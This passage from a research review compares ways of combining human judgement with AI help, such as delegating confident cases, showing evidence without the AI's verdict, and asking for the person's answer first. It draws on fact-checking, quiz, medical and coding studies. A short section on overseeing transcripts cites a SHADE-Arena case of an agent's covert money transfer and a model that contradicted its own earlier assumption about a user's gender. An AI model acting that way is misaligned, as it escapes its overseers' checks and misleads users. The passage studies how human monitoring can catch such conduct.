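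Because V is convex here (its curve bends upwards), showing exact estimates is always at least as good as blurring them. If confident estimates made people stop working, V could stop being convex, and the designer might do better to hide some information.

The main assumption behind all this is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the interface words it or whether an estimate of 57% comes from one kind of case or a mixture of very different ones.

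#### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. They could search the web, and they saw estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, which had no web access in this experiment. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus entries in a lottery that rewarded accuracy.

People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, and the model would have been right half the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than they would have been following it.

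The best policy was therefore to automate those confident cases and give people the rest, with the estimate on screen. In the second stage, 2,000 new people tried this policy and four others:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy expected from first stage | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
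| People decide everything | The exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average for their cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

When people decided every case, seeing the AI's estimate raised their accuracy by 3.4 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them its estimate added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Giving those remaining cases to people was still worthwhile, because the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone.

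This suggests that case delegation can make suggestions nearly redundant, at least in this setting. But the suggestion was only a probability, and it was always close to 50% on the delegated statements, so the result may not apply to suggestions that include reasons or sources.

The best policy also left little room for improvement. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical classifier to combine people's stated probabilities with the AI's estimates as accurately as possible. It was right 75.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the policy people used.

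#### Why people ignored good estimates

People gave too much weight to their own evidence. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model to separate this overconfidence from distrust of the AI. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust would have added only 0.1.

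The exact split is uncertain because the model assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, but it agrees with the photograph experiments, in which people were willing to use the AI but misjudged themselves. However, an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that professional radiologists distrusted the AI and were not overconfident. Advice to trust the AI more might therefore suit some professionals better than lay raters.

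People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. This drop in effort made their own evidence only slightly less accurate on average.

#### What a stronger model leaves for people

Because V describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer model's estimates without running another experiment. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with web access. Alone, it was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. If people judged every statement with the model's estimates on screen, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

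Even the gain of 0.3 points may be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that people would do as well on statements where Sol has low confidence as they did on statements where GPT-4o had low confidence. Sol can search the web, so the statements where its confidence is still low are probably harder. There were already signs of this problem in the second stage, where people without any estimates did 1.6 points better than expected, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people.

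Some of the remaining errors also come from faults in the official answers. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that 12 of those answers were wrong or ambiguous.

### The same people with delegation and suggestions

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both kinds of help in a quiz tournament. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, competed in 24 matches. Each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

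The matches had two types of question. On buzzer questions, any player or AI could interrupt and answer, and an early wrong answer lost the team points and barred the whole team from answering that question again. The team couldn't review an AI's answer before the AI gave it, but it could mute an AI that buzzed badly for the rest of the game. On bonus questions, the team recorded its own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each AI before giving a final answer.

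#### Muting the AI

Muting helped eight of the nine teams. The researchers estimate that those teams captured 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost points. These figures are estimates because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had stayed silent.

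Teams muted an AI about 150 times. The 387 "delegation decisions" reported in the abstract are recorded answers to buzzer questions. Muting is also cruder than the button in the photograph experiments, because it removes the AI from every remaining buzzer question, including those it would have answered well.

#### Using the suggestions

On the bonus questions, suggestions helped a great deal:

| | Accuracy |
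|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| Oracle choice among the team's and AIs' first answers | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is strong complementarity. The teams did slightly better than the oracle because they could form a new answer after discussing the suggestions and explanations.

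Lay raters in the 2026 comparisons gained much less from suggestions than the quiz players, who were experts, worked in teams and saw two different AIs. The quiz players also improved with practice. When the AIs disagreed on the hardest questions, teams picked the right AI 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. The setting was unusually favourable, however, because the question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AIs had different weaknesses.

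#### Rejecting good suggestions and following bad ones

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. The abstract of the conference version gives these rates as 3.7% and 1.5%.

The 3.9% and 1.7% rates are approximate because their denominators, 998 and 666 cases, don't match the study's other figures. Together they make 1,664, but the study recorded only 1,440 decisions. The paper's accuracy figures also imply that the team's first answer was wrong only about 824 times.

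They also average over very different situations. The 3.9% represents about 39 missed suggestions, about 20 of which came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams that were confident in a wrong answer missed 16.9% of the correct suggestions, while unsure teams missed 1.1%. Teams were unsure in 820 of the 998 cases, so the low overall rate mostly reflects unsure teams accepting the answer they were given.

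The 1.7% also averages over two different groups of cases. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to change it. In the other 62, neither AI agreed, and teams abandoned the right answer about eight times (12.9%). Overreliance was therefore much more common in this second group, although eight cases are too few for a precise rate.

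The study can't show whether delegation or suggestions work better, because it used different questions for each and measured one in points and the other in accuracy. But it does hint at why suggestions may be easier to use well. Teams could check an AI's suggested answer and explanation against the question, whereas they had only its track record when deciding whether to mute it.

### Dividing the parts of a task

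When people choose which parts of a case to do themselves and which to give to an AI, they may choose badly even after seeing how well the AI does on each part. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 611 people who played farmers and forecast how much water two invented crops would need.

People received a rule of thumb for one crop and could forecast its needs fairly well, but the other crop's needs were much harder to forecast. People could make each forecast themselves or delegate it to the AI, which either gave the best possible forecasts for both crops or made systematic errors on one of them.

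The AI's performance on one crop affected whether people used it for the other, though it should not have. When the AI made errors on the hard crop, people delegated fewer of the easy forecasts, even though the AI's easy forecasts were still the best available. When it made errors on the easy crop, people could become more willing to delegate forecasts for the hard crop.

An AI may therefore lose people's trust on steps it does well because of mistakes on steps it does badly. This experiment tested only the division of work, because the two forecasts were separate and nobody had to combine them.

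In the 2026 comparisons, the model divided the work, with mixed results. A designer can instead fix the steps in advance, as the legal experts did for the debt-collection cases in the experiment by Worledge and colleagues. Assisted students did better in that experiment, but the accuracy comparison covered the same legal requirements with and without help, so it measured the value of AI advice on each step rather than of splitting the case.

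People's own impressions are a poor measure of whether a division of work succeeded. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who had been more comfortable delegating to AI finished their session more satisfied and much more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but graders found their work no more complete or valid than that of the others.

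## Showing evidence without the AI's answer

Lists and pre-filled subtasks both show people the model's answers. An AI can instead find the evidence people need and leave the judgement to them. Jain and colleagues tested this in 2025 by showing raters different parts of an AI's work on the same fact-checking task.

### The fact-checking assistant

The raters judged 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. The raters came from Prolific and had no special skill in fact-checking.

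Jain and colleagues built the assistant by training a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web, copy the most useful quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. To check whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, for example, it might quote the recommended daily intake (40 mg) from one page and the amount in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 mg) from another. A program confirmed that the quotations matched the search results word for word.

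The assistant checked each sentence 50 times. Jain and colleagues discarded badly formatted attempts, then used the most common verdict among the rest and took the share of those attempts that agreed with it as the confidence.

### Routing at a confidence of 0.62

In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences without help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, majorities 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

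The router kept the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the human majority. On the 280 sentences it sent to people, unassisted majorities were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts therefore gained about 30 correct sentences and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Routing worked because the AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on these sentences than on the full set, while people's was only 9 points lower. The gain in overall accuracy is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they reported results on. But routing with a range of other thresholds below 0.74 was also more accurate than the AI alone.

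### Ten conditions

For the second round, Jain and colleagues divided the raters into ten groups. One worked without help, and the other nine each saw a different display of the assistant's work. Eight of the displays showed parts of its output. The ninth was a simple debate, with one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't.

The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. "Evidence" means the selected quotations, which always came with the search results. Most figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the paper's statistical results.

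| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right (about 170) | AI wrong (about 110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | about 71–73% | about 62–65% |
| Evidence only | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning | about 69–71% | about 76–82% | about 54–58% |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | about 69–71% | about 76–82% | about 54–58% |
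| Verdict only | about 69–71% | about 76–82% | about 54–58% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 77% | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | about 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69–71% | about 84% | about 47% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 58% |

Evidence alone was the only display that made people significantly more accurate than no help. It raised accuracy by eight points when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right but lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. The second 2026 comparison showed the same kind of overreliance.

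The quotations came from an attempt that had reached the AI's majority verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, raters saw evidence from research that had ended in a mistake. Raters still did no worse than people without help, perhaps because an exact quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

The assistant's choice of quotations also seems to have mattered, because search results alone hardly improved accuracy. Raters who saw only search results took the longest, though all nine displays made raters slower than they were without help.

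The debate display did worst overall, though not significantly worse than no help. It had twice as much text as the next-longest display, and Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of two-sided explanations.

#### How strong the result is

The benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain than the harm of adding a verdict. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, but Jain and colleagues compared each of nine displays against no help. If none of the displays had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong could be as high as 19%. Evidence alone was also not significantly better than most other displays. There is much stronger support for the finding that the reasoning and verdict together misled people when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001).

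Jain and colleagues also repeated three of the conditions with new raters, who could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters' accuracy was 72.4% with evidence alone and 68.9% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

The bonus did not reduce overreliance among raters who saw the reasoning and verdict, although higher pay had reduced it in the maze experiments. But the bonus did raise unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. Pay may make raters try harder without making it easier for them to reject a plausible but wrong argument.

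#### When a verdict would be worth showing

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If people reacted to the displays as they did in the second round, adding the reasoning and verdict would beat evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. But above about 76%, the AI would do better without a human rater.

That leaves almost no range in which a system with good routing should show people the AI's full analysis. The router sends people the sentences on which the AI's verdict is least reliable and so most likely to mislead them. An interface that works well on a full set of questions may therefore work poorly on the ones people are sent.

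### Evidence beside a visible verdict

Hiding the verdict may matter less if people can easily read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) always showed the AI's verdict and its confidence, with two source documents one click away on the same page. For each of eight claims, the 208 participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

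Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions, the AI's explanation in 51.8% and its verdict in 41.1%. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much access to them reduced overreliance. Choosing "do more research" is also easier than deciding that the AI is wrong.

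The researchers did randomly assign the explanations. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw one type of written explanation and 57% of those who saw the other. Explanations therefore replaced some reading, which may help explain why Jain and colleagues' raters did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its reasoning as well as its quotations.

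In an early version of the task, people judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and changed the question to draw attention back to the AI. Only three people tried the early version, but their behavior suggests that when people have short documents and enough time to read them, the AI's answer may not need to be hidden.

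### Raters with more practice

After the second round, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw evidence alone. With their majority answers on the 280 sentences, the router reached 91.3%. In a final round, they tested four conditions again:

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Unassisted people, first round | 89.3% |
| People with evidence only, extra round | 91.3% |
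| Unassisted people, final round | 90.3% |
| People with evidence only, final round | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and verdict, final round | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, final round | 88.9% |

The paper's main result is the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, but those figures come from different rounds. The extra round was open to all earlier participants and collected more ratings per sentence. In the final round, where assisted and unassisted raters worked under the same conditions, evidence added only 0.2 points, or about four of the 1,918 sentences.

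Unassisted raters had improved a lot by then. Individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second. They now did about as well without help as people in the second round had done with evidence. Evidence no longer made a clear difference, and people who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than people without help.

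Practice is the obvious explanation. Raters who have learned to find good sources gain less from an assistant that does the searching, and because they are right more often on their own, misleading verdicts can turn more of their right answers wrong. But better or more motivated raters may also have been more likely to return. Because every round used the same sentences and people could take part in more than one condition, some "unassisted" raters may already have seen the assistant's work on the same sentence, which would make the conditions look more alike.

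#### What this means for single-session studies

A study with one short session mainly measures how much an interface helps beginners. Here, the apparent benefit of evidence disappeared, and the fullest display, which at first had no clear overall effect, became harmful. Raters in the study by Xu and colleagues worked for less than an hour on average, so the results may not predict what happens when people do the job every day.

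Running more sessions isn't enough if the comparison group was measured only in earlier ones. If Jain and colleagues had stopped after the extra round, the whole two-point rise would have looked like the effect of evidence. A better test would keep each person in one randomly chosen condition for several weeks, give them new sentences in every session, and measure unassisted raters throughout.

### Asking for the person's answer first

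A designer can also delay the AI's answer until the person has given their own, rather than withhold it completely. Buçinca and colleagues tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they follow the AI. In the other two, people waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion or had to click a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. These are the results for picking the right ingredient:

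| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once, with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Seeing a wrong suggestion immediately made people miss some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, and the forcing designs recovered fewer than half of those answers. The designs also didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people seem to have rejected some good advice as well as bad.

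The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a pause. People also tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them make fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong. Users might therefore turn the protection off if a company lets them choose their own settings.

#### Newer tests

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared both orders in a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis of a written case from the start. Others gave their own answers first, then saw the AI's analysis and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed.

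Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial is therefore a poor test of whether answering first protects people from bad advice.

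Asking people first may also bias the AI. Doctors in the study's answer-first group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but judging by the transcripts, the answers seem to have influenced its analysis. A designer who wants an independent second opinion should have the AI answer before it receives the person's view.

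People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's may still change it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' assessments made with AI advice to their own baseline assessments. On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's recommendation, and the advice had more influence under time pressure. This shift isn't necessarily overreliance, since the average of two estimates is often more accurate than either when their errors are independent.

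### When there is nothing to look up

Showing people evidence without the AI's answer suits fact-checking because the web often has a source that settles the question. Many judgements have no such source, but an AI may still be able to supply a useful fact.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. In separate experiments, a simulated AI gave a recommendation and an explanation immediately, gave both after people had answered, or gave only an explanation, such as "avocados are a significant source of fat". All three kinds of help improved people's choices.

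An explanation without a recommendation was also the only form of help tested that improved people's later, unaided answers to questions about the same food facts. They gained 34% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 14% for questions on which they had received no help, and the result replicated in a second sample. People who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation learned no more than they did without help.

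Withholding the answer can therefore work without a search engine if the AI gives people a fact they can apply. But the AI in these experiments was always right. If it had wrongly said that a food was high in fat, people could have checked the claim only against their own knowledge. Jain and colleagues' raters could at least open the page a quotation came from.

#### Evidence that adds no facts

In some systems, the "evidence" is the features that influenced a model's prediction. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave people 20 survey-style facts about a person and asked how likely that person was to earn more than the median income. One group could click to see which facts counted for and against a high income in a statistical model, without seeing the model's estimate.

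The evidence didn't significantly improve people's estimates, even though they could earn up to £6 for accuracy. They paid little attention to it. Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues in which similar evidence did improve people's decisions about whether house prices were low, medium or high, without taking more time. That task had only six features, which may have made the evidence easier to use.

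In the income task, all 20 facts were already on the screen. The evidence only showed how the model weighed them, so anyone who compared the two sides could roughly work out the missing estimate. Showing this evidence is much closer to showing the AI's answer than to showing a quotation the person hadn't seen.

Highlighting part of a text can also suggest an answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked tutors and online workers to judge decisions made during tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled participants whether the suggestions came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text.

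#### Finding evidence inside a transcript

For oversight, the useful evidence is often in the material under review. In the SHADE-Arena example, an assistant could show the agent's money transfer beside its instructions, without calling the agent suspicious. In the conversation about eating disorders, the assistant could show the reply that assumed the user was male beside the model's later statement that it had no information about the user's gender. In both cases, the rater could check the relevant lines without accepting the assistant's interpretation.

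Showing evidence without the AI's answer wouldn't help much with Attune, because which reply the user preferred depends on the unseen earlier conversation or the user's own tastes. An AI could point out differences between the replies, but it would have to decide which ones mattered, which is most of the judgement.

Even when the AI has the complete transcript, it might leave out the most important passage. A rater who reads 20 selected lines instead of 2,000 will probably miss a harmful action that the AI also missed. Jain and colleagues' results don't show how serious this risk is, because their raters could search the web for anything the assistant had failed to find. A direct test would give raters long transcripts with selected passages but no verdict, and omit the decisive action from some of the selections.

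## Lists and delegation in medicine and software work

Most people in the experiments so far had no special training in the task and little to lose from a wrong answer. Researchers have also measured how often doctors and programmers get the right result with help from a list of diagnoses, an AI that sorts mammograms or an AI that writes code. None of these studies repeats the 2026 comparisons, because each tests only one form of help or compares two quite different tools.

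### A list of possible diagnoses

When the cause of an illness is unclear, doctors write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible conditions. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's list could improve the doctor's own.

The study used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 20 specialists in internal medicine, with a median of nine years' experience. Two doctors read each case, and each first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One of the two, chosen at random, then revised the list using web search and medical references. The other doctor could use the same resources and AMIE, a Google model trained for medical reasoning. Doctors using AMIE had a suggested first question, a request for its ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons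 for them, and could then ask more.

| | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | Right diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Doctors who used AMIE had the right diagnosis somewhere on their list more often than those who used search (p = 0.03). But they put it first only 0.9 percentage points more often, a difference of about three cases. AMIE seems to have widened the range of conditions that doctors considered without making them better at choosing among them. A wider range is useful if the doctor can order tests to rule conditions out, but many decisions need a single answer.

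The published counts also show how often help made a list worse. Before using AMIE, doctors had the right diagnosis on about 94 lists. They then added it to 73 more and dropped it from 11. The doctors with search started with about 109, gained 37 and lost 12. Doctors using AMIE thus lost about 12% of their initial right diagnoses, and those using search lost 11%. By contrast, assisted panels in the second 2026 comparison lost about two-fifths of their right answers where the model was wrong. The doctors could keep a right diagnosis more easily, because they could add AMIE's suggestions without giving up their own. The 12% also covers all the cases, including those that AMIE got right.

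These counts also suggest that the AMIE group happened to start about five points behind the search group, so comparing final scores probably understates how much AMIE helped.

Still, doctors using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, even though they could see images and laboratory tables that AMIE couldn't. According to interviews, doctors tended to stay with their first list, and having to write one before seeing AMIE's may have strengthened that tendency. They lost more correct answers by relying on AMIE too little than by relying on it too much.

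AMIE is now an old model. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 cases from the same series. Its list included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. A newer model's list would include the right diagnosis more often, so doctors would have more chances to pick it from the list and fewer chances to add one the model had missed.

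However, doctors don't always benefit from a strong model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial scored open-ended reasoning rather than whether a list contained the diagnosis, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Sorting mammograms for one or two readers

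In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The AI took over one subtask, deciding how many radiologists should read each scan. It gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

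The AI also helped the radiologists read the scans. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists saw the risk score of every scan. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan without the marks. The researchers told them to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms.

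The table combines the final results with earlier counts from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Sensitivity is the share of the women's cancers that screening found. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

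| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI assistance, radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is the strongest evidence for any form of AI assistance covered here, because it comes from a large randomised trial in ordinary practice.

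The rise in sensitivity needs careful reading, though, because the additional cancers found at screening would have raised it to 78.4% even if interval cancers hadn't fallen. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.41). Some of the other 65 or so additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the lowest-grade early cancers didn't increase, which suggests that many were worth finding. But the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

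The researchers set out to show that AI support didn't increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The result narrowly met that standard, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

#### Why the trial can't separate sorting from help

The AI group received both sorting and help, and no group received only one. Radiologists who found a cancer on a scan that scored 10 might have done so because of the second reader, the high score, the marks or, for the riskiest scans, the instruction to call the woman back. Lång and colleagues combined these on purpose because they expected radiologists who knew the risk to miss fewer cancers on high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

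Scans for one reader and scans for two appeared on separate worklists, which revealed the risk, so hiding the marks wouldn't have been enough to isolate the effect of the sorting. A trial that separated the effect of the AI's sorting from that of its help with reading would need at least two more groups. In one, the AI would sort the scans but radiologists would see no scores or marks. In the other, two radiologists would read every scan with the AI's help.

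The saving in work must come from the sorting, since more than nine in ten scans had one reader instead of two. The cause of the additional cancers detected is less clear, but the scores and marks probably account for much of the increase, because removing a reader should, if anything, cause radiologists to miss some cancers.

A British study supports this division. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran a different AI on the scans of 10,889 women in Aberdeen and assessed the functions separately. Radiologists re-examined 1,345 scans that the AI had flagged but the usual readers had cleared, and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine screening. In a simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a scan was clear. This cut the readings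 by 37% and missed none of the 106 cancers. But a simulation can't show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew that no colleague would check their work.

#### A score that separates easy cases from hard ones

Sorting worked in Sweden because the risk score was good at separating scans with cancer from those without. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% of scans that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. The 30,464 scans with scores of 7 or less contained six. The confidence scores in the two 2026 comparisons were much worse at showing where human attention was needed.

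Part of this concentration could be circular, because radiologists looked harder at high-scoring scans. But Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies that applied the same version of the AI to old scans, and its top group also contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. It contained only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which weren't yet visible. The score was therefore less reliable on the cancers where independent help would be most valuable.

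### Coding assistants and coding agents

A completion assistant suggests the next lines of code, which the programmer keeps or rejects. The suggestion is much like a list with one answer. A coding agent takes on a whole task, edits files, runs the code and tries to fix what fails. The programmer reviews the result, so using an agent is closer to case delegation.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, which offers completions and a chat window, with the agent OpenHands. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. Each student did one type of task with both tools, either analysing data from the web, adding a feature to existing software or fixing a bug.

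The students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = 0.02). With 20 students, that is five correct solutions versus 12, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Three of the four researchers also worked for the company behind OpenHands.

Copilot users mostly pasted the task into the chat window and let the AI write the code, as they did with the agent, so this wasn't really a test of completions. The main difference was that the agent also installed the necessary software, ran the code and looked for errors, while Copilot users had to do much of this themselves within their 40 minutes. Nobody solved either of the data-analysis tasks with Copilot.

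Chen and colleagues would have had to run OpenHands alone on the final versions of the tasks to establish that the 60% reflected complementarity, with students and the agent achieving together what the agent couldn't do by itself. They chose the tasks from sets on which the agent had failed alone in an earlier evaluation, but an agent can fail once and succeed on another attempt, and they had altered some of the tasks.

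In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also measured correctness. They randomly assigned computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Of the 59 students they recruited, 54 passed the attention checks. Students with the agent met more of the game's requirements. Everyone then had to add features to their own code with only the chatbot, and the students who had used the agent did little better than the others. They scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked.

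After adjusting for scores on the first task, Balepur and colleagues found that agent users did worse at adding features. That adjustment is risky because the tools had affected those first scores. A student who did well with only snippets was probably a better programmer than one who got the same score with an agent. The finding that agent users understood the program less is firmer, and it matters for oversight because people who don't understand a program will find it harder to notice its problems.

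In other research on agents, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) examined development speed and code quality, and *SWE-chat* (2026) counted security flaws, but neither measured whether tasks were completed correctly.

### What differs from the lay-rater experiments

Experts can compare the AI's advice with their own judgment. Most of the 16 Swedish radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year. They called back only 39% of the women in the AI's highest-risk group, although they were instructed to call back nearly all of them. Lay raters who can't interpret a molecule's spectrum have no comparable basis for rejecting a suggestion.

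Wrong AI advice can still mislead experts. Sánchez describes a trial in which it misled doctors who had been taught about AI's limits, and an experiment in which mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. Regular use of AI may also weaken doctors' skills. In one study, doctors' unassisted detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared the same service before and after this change, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

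Feedback can teach people when to trust a tool. The Swedish radiologists could learn from follow-up tests whether the women they called back had cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this learning may explain why the increase in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, though chance could also explain it. The feedback was uneven, because a missed cancer might not appear for months or years. Programmers can find many mistakes within seconds by running their code, but raters who judge whether an AI's message is deceptive have no such test.

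Only the mammography trial had real stakes, because a mistake could delay a patient's treatment. McDuff and colleagues used published cases and paid doctors no bonus for accuracy, and Chen and colleagues gave each student a $35 gift card. These two studies are therefore better evidence of what trained people can do with AI than of how carefully people check it when someone could be harmed.

The mammography AI also had a much narrower job than the general models in the 2026 comparisons. Its makers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, and set its scores so that each would apply to about a tenth of scans. GPT-5-mini had to split questions about chemistry, long stories and deceptive tutors without comparable preparation. Even a specialised tool needs checking when it moves to a new setting. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues had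 no time to recalibrate their AI. It flagged 14.6% of scans, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, and its exclusion rules left about one scan in ten unread.
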